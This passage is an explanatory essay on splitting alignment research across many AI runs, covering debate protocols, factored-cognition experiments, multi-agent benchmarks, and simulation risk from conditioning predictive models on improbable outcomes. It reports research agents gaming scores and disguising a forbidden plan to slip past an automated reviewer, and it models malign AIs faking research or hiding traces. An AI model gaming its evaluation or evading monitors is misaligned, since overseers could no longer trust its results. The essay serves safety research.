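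*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Another AI, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn, until they reach something a person can judge. In each round, the prover earns points if the estimator's new probabilities don't fit the earlier ones, and in the last round if they don't fit the human's verdict. A bigger gap earns more points, but only if the prover predicted the direction of the error correctly.

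Suppose a dishonest prover splits its claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

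But an estimator can spread small doubts over a true argument too. An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. If a reviewer overturns ten of those 40 at random, each of the 40 has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear. The argument from the majority therefore has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because one false step chosen at random makes it fail, although each step had only a one-in-ten chance of being the false one.

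With d levels of division, training needs roughly ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal, so the value of ρ makes a large difference. A 1,000-step proof, split into tens on three levels, would take about 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking every step. If each level were as stable as the drug example, about 64 would be enough. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and keeping debate for fuzzier evidence.

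If the prover has no stable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim, even when both AIs correctly classify it as true. The protocol still rejects false claims on average, so it needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. This guarantee holds across many questions, not for each one, and it assumes that the human judgements at the lowest level of the argument are correct. That assumption is a problem for alignment research, because people who judge a new safety method usually want it to work, which could bias them. Barnes welcomed the formal result but said that it doesn't solve the examples in the original post. Nobody yet knows how many research questions have stable arguments.

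### A sweep of experiments and a search for a definition

Suppose a team wants to know which of 1,000 training recipes best stops a model from flattering its users, and plans to build a test to score each model. Designing the test takes two weeks, and trying a recipe takes a day. The whole job would take 1,014 days if the team tried the recipes one at a time, but 15 days if it tried them all at once, which is about 68 times as fast. The work is already divided by recipe, and no run depends on another's results.

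The result is also fairly easy to check, though the team shouldn't simply trust the top score. If all 1,000 recipes were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two points, the best one would still score more than six points above the average. Repeating the top ten a few times would show whether their high scores were due to chance, and would also keep one bad run from overturning the conclusion.

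The team can't learn from these runs whether its test measures the kind of flattery that matters. Someone had to decide that during the first two weeks, and such work may be much harder to divide.

A natural first definition of corrigibility is that a corrigible AI never resists being switched off. But an AI could obey every order to switch off and still talk people out of ever giving one. The definition then has to say which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, a question nobody had thought to ask before the counterexample was found. A thousand workers could usefully look for counterexamples at the same time, but only to the current definition, and somebody has to understand why it failed before they can write a better one. If this sequential work is 80 per cent of the total, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.25, however many runs the team uses.

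The other doubts apply here too. As Alfour complained, there is no score for judging whether a proposed split is good. A worker who sees only one counterexample can't notice that it needs the same repair as another worker's. The claim that a definition is right is also very unstable, since the definition can fit a thousand cases and fail on the next.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had this difficulty with their own definition of stability. Their first version used conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others), which led to an error in their main theorem. A July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. According to the revision, three researchers who were not among the original authors found and fixed the error.

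This partly supports the hope for divided work, because newcomers can evidently check a long argument and find errors its authors missed. But the flaw was in a definition that the main theorem depended on, so correcting it also meant working out what could still be proved.

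## Experiments on dividing work among people and among model runs

In Ought's first experiments on factored cognition, people did the work. In one, called relay programming, they collaborated on programming puzzles. A later experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tested whether people could judge an argument correctly if each saw only a small piece of it.

Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert picked out quotes that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

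The analysis covered 49 arguments, about half of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the claim, the method classified 55 per cent of claims correctly. Adding quotes raised this to 65 per cent, and adding subclaims as well raised it to 69 per cent, a further gain of about two claims. Ought chose the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the data. With both quotes and subclaims, two other rules it tried gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent, because judges who looked at the same step often disagreed widely.

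Most of the false claims that got through did so because judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Evidence of their real age was scattered across the review, so the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quote. The book-summarising model had failed in much the same way when it mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal.

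### Subquestions in separate contexts

In 2023, Anthropic tested decomposition with a language model in every role. Models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. Reading this reasoning would be a convenient way to check a model's work, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, tested whether answering subquestions in separate contexts would make the written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

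One of their examples is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With factored decomposition, the model first lists subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. Separate calls answer them without seeing the original question, and a final call uses the answers to reply. The researchers also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in one context. They ran each method on 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

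| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading hint | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

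A model that relies on its written reasoning should change its answer when someone damages that reasoning, so higher numbers are better in the second and third rows. Writing subquestions in a single context achieved most of the improvement in the third row, but it did not protect against misleading hints, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. Using separate contexts did protect against them, because the calls that answered the subquestions usually did not receive the hint.

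The drawback was a loss of about four points of accuracy. Factored decomposition still did better than answering without any written reasoning on the two sets of questions that naturally require several steps. On elementary science questions it did worse, with 85.7 per cent correct against 88.0 per cent, so dividing a question that doesn't need it can lower accuracy slightly. The model was an early version of Claude, and current models would answer most of these questions easily. The result about hints probably depends less on the model's ability, since no model can be influenced by a hint that isn't in its prompt.

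### A million small steps

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

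Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and made separate calls for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. That output went into the prompt for the next move, so the runs were chained, but only a few lines of text passed from one to the next.

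For each move, MAKER kept calling the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each call is right with probability p, that mistakes are independent, and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting s moves right in a row is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power s. If the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time and there is no voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. MAKER required a lead of three and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

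This reliability takes surprisingly few calls. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, reaching a lead of three takes barely more than three calls per move, and the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the steps have to be small. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each right 99 per cent of the time, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, so getting three matching correct sequences would take tens of thousands of calls.

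Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If the model makes the same wrong move in a certain position 60 per cent of the time, that move will be the first to get a three-vote lead 77 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that calls failed on the same move more often than they would if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confused reasoning, so MAKER discarded them. This reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

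A short program can solve this puzzle without a language model. The prompt also contained the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can make one. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version that works out how to divide large multiplications itself, with other model calls voting on the proposed divisions. This is closer to what factored cognition requires, although multiplication also has well-known methods.

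### Long documents and wide searches

Other systems from 2025 let a model decide how to split up its work. The system in *Recursive Language Models* stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python environment, where the model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls. The model can choose pieces to suit the question, unlike in the 2021 book summaries, which followed a fixed procedure.

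Shorter calls help because models tend to become less accurate as their input grows, even when all of it fits in the context window. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5 mini with recursion did better than the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult long-input tests, and cost less per question.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes a team of AI agents that searches for information. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the search and starts several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which search in parallel. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent in Anthropic's internal tests. It did best on broad questions with many separate parts. One example was finding the board members of every information technology company in the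 S&P 500, which agents can do company by company.

But the team also used much more computation. Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

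### Teams with a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to separate these two effects. They gave each team as a whole the same limit on reasoning steps as a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In the independent teams, agents worked in isolation and a final step joined their answers, so the runs were parallel. In the centralised teams, another agent assigned the work and checked the results over several rounds, so the runs were chained. The table shows a single agent's average score on each task, then how much higher or lower the teams scored relative to that score.

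| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The financial task divides well because one agent can read news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft does not divide well, since a single agent could look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and make the wall in three turns. A centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the crafting agent could have done everything itself. The messages between them used up steps that the task needed.

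Averaged over all the tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. Kim and colleagues also scored each task for complexity, based on how difficult it was and how much its steps depended on each other. Teams did far better than single agents on financial analysis and far worse on Minecraft crafting, although the two tasks had nearly the same complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42. A better guide to how well teams did was whether the work could be split into parts that agents could do at the same time.

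Parallel runs did worse than centralised teams on five of the six tasks. However, this was a harsh test, because the final step didn't compare the answers or take a vote. A person who read all the answers and threw out the bad ones should do better. The fixed budget also left each agent with fewer steps, which wouldn't be a problem for someone who could give every run as much time as it needed.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. When the study counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

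They also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of a task's problems. On that basis, teams should become less useful for any given task as models improve, though new tasks will still be hard for a single agent. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical model behind it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores on held-out data, and two of the six tests used just 20 problems for each combination. The statistical model was more reliable at predicting which team structure would do best, and was right in 87 per cent of held-out cases.

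*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency per token doesn't change steadily as the number of agents grows, and that organising how agents communicate can keep coordination overhead down.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

None of these tests involved alignment research. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters judged which of two chat replies was better, and a model eight times its size learned from these unreliable judgments. The nine agents took a combined 800 hours to reach their score of 0.97, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

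The human score of 0.23 was fairly easy to beat. Two of the paper's authors had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, or about 112 hours if each worked eight hours a day, while the agents were trying to invent new ones. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so their final score partly reflects picking whatever did best on that particular test.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. They also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a coding task where the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak model's judgments, agents instead ran the code to see if it worked. The researchers fixed some of these loopholes, but the agents found others.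 Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

Gaming doesn't fully explain the agents' success, because their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they hadn't used to develop it. Another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The method that Anthropic tried on a production model had scored 0.78 in the experiment but showed no clear benefit on that model. Wen and colleagues thought they might not have adapted it well enough. They also noted that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

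The different starting points mattered. A second team of nine agents without them soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own answers. It progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so nine runs may explore much less than nine times as much as a single run. Giving each copy a vague direction was an easy remedy that doesn't require the runs to exchange anything. More detailed instructions were counterproductive. When Claude generated specific research ideas in advance, many sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents wasted time on them.

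### Ten alignment failures

The follow-up by Chen and colleagues covered ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks. An attempt's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is low when a method makes little progress on even one benchmark. For example, if there were only two benchmarks, closing 81 per cent of the gap on one and 1 per cent on the other would give a geometric mean of 9 per cent, although the ordinary average would be 41 per cent.

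By this measure, the best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, their improvements didn't carry over to an unseen one.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems contributed 30 ideas for seven of them, spending up to eight hours on each idea. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. At about $4 per agent-hour, five agents would have cost around $130 in model calls by then. An idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200 at the rate Anthropic paid the researchers.

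But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per problem, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. Some of those ideas might have worked after corrections. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct contest between people and agents, and suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

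Thirty agent runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, and giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which varied starting points helped. One possible explanation is that variety matters less when a problem already has a standard remedy that works, as these did. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from an earlier paper.

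Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy experiment without the shared forum to test how much the agents gained from sharing results. The score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the agents kept nearly three-quarters of the improvement. This is only weak support for avoiding chained runs, because each version was run once. Each agent also kept a file of its own earlier attempts and built on them, so the runs weren't fully parallel. In a similar test, removing the initial literature review lowered the score by more, from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

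A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The rules were tighter than in the first experiment, since agents handed in a trained model and never saw the test questions. But the count includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

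In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, with only 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5's result may be inflated, because it had been working to improve its score on the same automated audit that produced these figures.

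A more cautiously worded version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The qualifier "well-characterized" matters because the agents started with problems that other people had already defined and learned to measure.

### Why some divisions work

Each of MAKER's moves depended on the moves before it, so one wrong position would have ruined everything after it. Dividing the work still succeeded, while dividing the much shorter Minecraft tasks did not. In the puzzle, the position of the disks contained all the information about earlier moves that the next call needed, and voting made it very likely that the position was right. Dependence between parts does less damage when each part can pass on a short, complete and reliable result, but a half-finished research project is rarely that easy to hand over.

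The puzzle also came with a known way to divide it, as did the list of companies in Anthropic's search example. The alignment experiments did not need one, because every agent worked on the whole problem and the researchers kept the best attempt. This is a search over complete solutions, whereas factored cognition is supposed to build a solution out of parts. The results are therefore good evidence that many model runs can speed up some alignment research, but little evidence on whether alignment research can be divided into subquestions.

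A search like this needs a trustworthy, low-effort way to check each attempt, and agents are not yet good at providing one. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) includes a test of whether research agents can find where a result depends on gaming the score, and current agents did poorly. It also found that people still play a pivotal part in creating new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas didn't help, because the agents in that study received the benchmarks ready-made.

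Checking may also be more important when agents work in teams. According to Anthropic's summary of another of its 2026 studies, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, teams produce solutions that work better but are less aligned than those of single agents.

Much of alignment research has no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that agents doing such work will make systematic errors that nobody detects, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. People make such errors too, but agents that share weights and training data are more likely to make the same ones, so taking a vote among them, as MAKER did, could make a wrong answer look well supported.

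## Why separate short runs are safer for a predictive model

One reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for dividing alignment research is safety. A predictive model given an improbable conditional may attribute it to a malign AI, so several modest requests can be safer than one ambitious request. The estimate of how much safer comes from a short 2022 calculation that rests on strong assumptions.

### The chance that people wrote the answer

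In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger call a predicted world natural if no malign AI shapes it. Let n be the probability that the model assigns to a natural world before it receives any conditional. Let c be the probability that the event described in the conditional happens in a natural world. For example, the event might be that a well-known research group publishes a reliable test for deceptive models within two years.

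Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a malign AI would always make the condition come true. They reason that an AI that has already taken over its own world could stage fake alignment research there with little effort, in case people in another world run a predictor and copy what they find. The AI exists only in the prediction, but real people would read its text. Not every malign AI would do this, but the argument holds as long as some would.

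The condition can then come about in two ways. People meet it in a natural world with probability n × c, or a malign AI arranges it with probability 1 − n. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the world is natural once the model has received the condition is:

P(natural given condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose n is 0.99. If c is 0.1, the world is natural with probability 0.91. If c is 0.01, the probability falls to 0.50, and if c is 0.001, it falls to 0.09. The malign explanation has a prior probability of 1 per cent in all three cases. It is the more likely explanation in the last case because the natural explanation has become even less likely.

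Both n and c are the model's estimates, assuming a real model has such estimates at all. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the users' estimates can differ from the model's. For example, users might condition on a nuclear war that slows AI development, while the model has learned enough about international politics to assign that war an extremely low probability. If the users estimate c at 0.1 but the model's estimate is 0.001, they expect a 91 per cent chance of a human author and get 9 per cent. Users could query the model for its probabilities of various future events, but this is much harder for alternative versions of the present.

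### The floor on safe conditions

The two explanations are equally likely when c equals (1 − n)/n, which is about 0.01 if n is 0.99. Below that value, the text is more likely to come from a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues treat this value as the lowest probability a condition can safely have.

Adding evidence doesn't avoid the floor, because a malign AI could fake that evidence too, and each extra detail makes the condition less probable in a natural world. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend the broadest condition that would still produce something useful.

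An even chance of a malign author is acceptable only if people have no better option. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest never using a condition whose probability is below the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan succeeds. With n at 0.99, the odds of a malign AI are 1 to 99. If the other plan has a 20 per cent chance of success, its odds are 1 to 4, and the limit is about 0.0025. If it has an 80 per cent chance, the limit rises to about 0.04. Lucassen and Hubinger don't expect anyone to get close to this limit, because that would take extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

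The other plan might be to do the same thing in the real world. Suppose it would succeed there with probability c, and a prediction of its success would give people everything they need from it. Prediction is the better choice if nc/(nc + 1 − n) is greater than c, which simplifies to c < 2 − 1/n. If n is 0.99, prediction is better for any plan with less than about a 99 per cent chance of success, but if n is 0.5 or lower, it is never better. However, people can copy only text out of a predicted world, so they could bring back a proof but not an international agreement or a generation of trained researchers.

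Users can also try to raise n. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model only on older data and asking only about the past, when a malign AI was less likely to exist. If this raised n from 0.99 to 0.999, the floor would fall from about 0.01 to about 0.001. But the model couldn't learn from recent data, and its users couldn't ask about the future.

### Fewer predicted years

In the cases discussed so far, the malign AI existed before the predicted research began. Simulation risk also arises if somebody builds one during a long prediction, which is the reason for keeping runs short.

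Whether ten runs of five years are safer than one run of fifty years depends on when the danger arises. Suppose the model assigns a 2 per cent chance of such an AI to each predicted year. A fifty-year run stays natural with probability 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Ten independent five-year runs also cover fifty years, so the chance that all ten stay natural is the same.

Short runs are safer if later years are more dangerous than earlier ones. If the yearly chance that a run stops being natural is 0.2 per cent for the first five years and 5 per cent after that, a fifty-year run stays natural only about 10 per cent of the time. Ten separate five-year runs all stay natural about 90 per cent of the time, because each stops before the dangerous period. Lucassen and Hubinger recommend fitting as much work as possible into each run before the risk rises.

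A shorter run also makes any given achievement less likely, which lowers c. Solving alignment within fifty years is far more plausible than solving it within five. Short runs are therefore safe only if each is used to get a small result, so the approach needs problems that people can divide.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider making the later years safer, for example by conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories. Adding the disaster makes the condition less probable, which lowers the chance of a natural world. If the research has a probability of 0.1 and the disaster an independent probability of 0.2, the combined condition has a probability of 0.02, and the chance of a natural world falls from 91 to 66 per cent before the predicted research begins. The disaster would have to prevent a lot of later danger to make up for that drop.

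### Three small requests instead of a large one

Suppose a research result has three independent parts, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming about naturally. Requesting all three parts in a single run gives a c of 0.001 and a 9 per cent chance of a natural world. If three parallel runs are used instead, with one part requested in each, each run has a 91 per cent chance of a natural world, and the chance that all three are natural is 0.91³, or about 75 per cent.

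People then have to put the parts together themselves, because chaining the runs would undo much of the benefit.

Lucassen and Hubinger's own example shows that splitting doesn't always help. They consider a plan with two independent steps, which succeed naturally with probabilities x1 and x2. Two separate runs are better than a joint run if:

[nx1 / (nx1 + 1 − n)] × [nx2 / (nx2 + 1 − n)] > nx1x2 / (nx1x2 + 1 − n)

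Dividing both sides by nx1x2 and multiplying out the denominators gives:

n(nx1x2 + 1 − n) > (nx1 + 1 − n)(nx2 + 1 − n)

The term n²x1x2 appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by 1 − n leaves n > n(x1 + x2) + 1 − n, so separate runs win only if:

x1 + x2 < 2 − 1/n

If n is 0.99, the two probabilities must add up to less than about 0.99. The table gives the chance of success for two pairs of steps, assuming that one malign run makes the whole attempt fail and that a natural run always completes its step.

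| Approach | Steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | Steps with probabilities 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One run for both steps | 0.899 | 0.50 |
| A separate run for each step | 0.898 | 0.82 |
| First step in reality, second in a run | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Both steps in reality | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the first case, the joint run is slightly safer. Every run carries the base risk of 1 per cent, even when we ask for nothing unusual, so a separate run for the easy step adds that risk again with almost no benefit. In the second case, both steps are improbable, and splitting them removes much more risk than the extra run adds. If n is 0.5 or lower, the base risk is so high that splitting never helps.

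The third row shows that asking for the hard part and doing the easy part yourself is always worse in this model than asking for everything at once, even though it sounds more cautious. A malign AI would meet the extra condition without difficulty, while a natural world in which both steps succeed gives people both results. The comparison assumes that people have only a fixed chance of completing the easy step, so if they can do it reliably, they should do it themselves.

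The same formula gives the best number of parts. Suppose people could split a condition with a probability of 0.001 into any number of equally likely, independent parts. Three parts give a 75 per cent chance that every run is natural, seven give 83 per cent, and a hundred give only 34 per cent. Seven is the best number, and each part then has a probability of about 0.37. Real research rarely divides so evenly, but splitting should still be very useful for extremely improbable requests and harmful for requests that were already fairly likely.

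Whether splitting helps also depends on how independent the events are. If two events each have a probability of 0.1 but always happen together, the joint condition also has a probability of 0.1. A single run is then natural 91 per cent of the time, and splitting it into two would lower the chance that both are natural to 82 per cent.

### A hundred runs

If each run has a probability p of predicting a malign AI, and the runs are independent, then the chance of at least one bad run among N is:

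1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 independent runs has a 1 per cent chance of having a malign author, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues give a limit of roughly 1/p runs, where p is the chance per run, before users should expect a malign author. This seriously restricts the proposal, which relies on many runs to make up for each one being short.

Experiments on ordinary chatbots show that behaviour that is rare in one run can become likely across many. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 per cent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. These results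 show why a clean result from a handful of runs means little, but they are no evidence about the value of p, because they measure harmful replies to harmful requests rather than predictions of a malign AI.

The risk can also differ between runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that much of the risk of a harmful behaviour in a large deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to trigger it. Suppose nineteen runs have a 1 per cent risk each, and a twentieth asks for something so improbable that its risk is 50 per cent. The chance of at least one bad run is 59 per cent, and dropping the twentieth run cuts it to 17 per cent. A team with too much simulation risk should therefore look for its most ambitious request before reducing the number of runs.

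Finding that request by testing would be difficult. Angell and colleagues can estimate a harm probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. But their method needs a judge that can recognise a harmful answer, and a flawed alignment paper by a skilled manipulator would be dangerous because people couldn't recognise it as harmful.

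### Correlated runs and majority votes

The 63 per cent figure applies only if the model itself assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to a malign AI shaping the world, so that each run is a new draw. The model might instead assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1, with only its users unsure which. If they think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 1, then either all 100 runs are bad or none are, and the risk stays at 1 per cent however many runs they make.

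Lucassen and Hubinger expected this kind of correlation because a powerful model should have much more information about the world than its users do. But they noted that a malign AI could weaken the correlation by hiding its traces from the internet. This could make the model less certain about whether the AI exists without lowering the average probability that it does. The model's runs would then be more independent, so making many of them would be more dangerous.

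In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues suggest running the model several times on each question and taking the majority answer. If three independent runs each have a 1 per cent risk, the chance that at least two are bad is about 0.03 per cent. Correlation between runs slows the growth of risk as runs are added, but it also makes a majority vote less effective. In every row of the table, the average risk per run is 1 per cent, and the columns show the chance that a malign AI supplies the answer to at least one of 100 questions.

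| What the users believe | One run per question | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run has an independent 1% risk | 63% | 3% | almost 0% |
| There is a 10% chance that every run has a 10% risk, otherwise none | 10% | 9% | 0.3% |
| There is a 1% chance that every run is bad, otherwise none | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, however many voters there are, the error can't fall below the probability that something they all share makes most of them wrong. In the middle row, the shared factor raises each run's risk only to 10 per cent, so a large enough vote still works. In the bottom row, it makes every run bad, so voting can't help.

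Researchers can't yet measure how strongly malign predictions would correlate, but ordinary mistakes by language models correlate strongly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two runs of the same model on rough numerical estimates. By the standard formula, N runs with error correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent runs, so thirty runs were equivalent to about 1.1.

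Telling runs to think differently may not make their answers more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to make votes on competition mathematics more independent by giving each run a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), models that reason before answering are wrong less often, but their wrong answers agree more often, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

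The vote also has to happen before anyone reads the bad answers. Asking each of 100 questions three times takes 300 runs, and if each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 95 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues generally assume that reading such an output is fatal, and they worry that a predicted AI might even try to hack the computers it runs on. A program could compare short answers and discard the minority unread. Research papers would be much harder to compare, since two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common.

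### Making the AI guess

The whole calculation assumes that a malign AI can work out what condition users will choose and bring it about almost every time. In the discussion under the 2022 post, Adam Jermyn was struck by how much depends on this. If the AI has only a probability g of meeting the condition, the formula becomes:

P(natural given condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)g)

With n at 0.99 and c at 0.01, cutting g from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of a natural world from 50 to 91 per cent. If g is smaller than c, the condition is evidence against a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept the point in a footnote, saying that the floor falls along with g.

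Jermyn suggested making the AI guess which condition users will choose. Users could write ten equally good conditions and pick one at random, so even an AI that knew the list would be right at most a tenth of the time. The conditions could be as arbitrary as weather patterns, if each of 1,000 patterns would change the predicted world's politics in a useful direction.

Lucassen doubted that this gains anything. Suppose four conditions are mutually exclusive, and each has a one-in-four chance of happening naturally. An AI guessing at random also meets the chosen condition a quarter of the time, so conditioning on it doesn't make a malign AI any more likely. But users would have got the same benefit without any condition, because one of the four was bound to happen.

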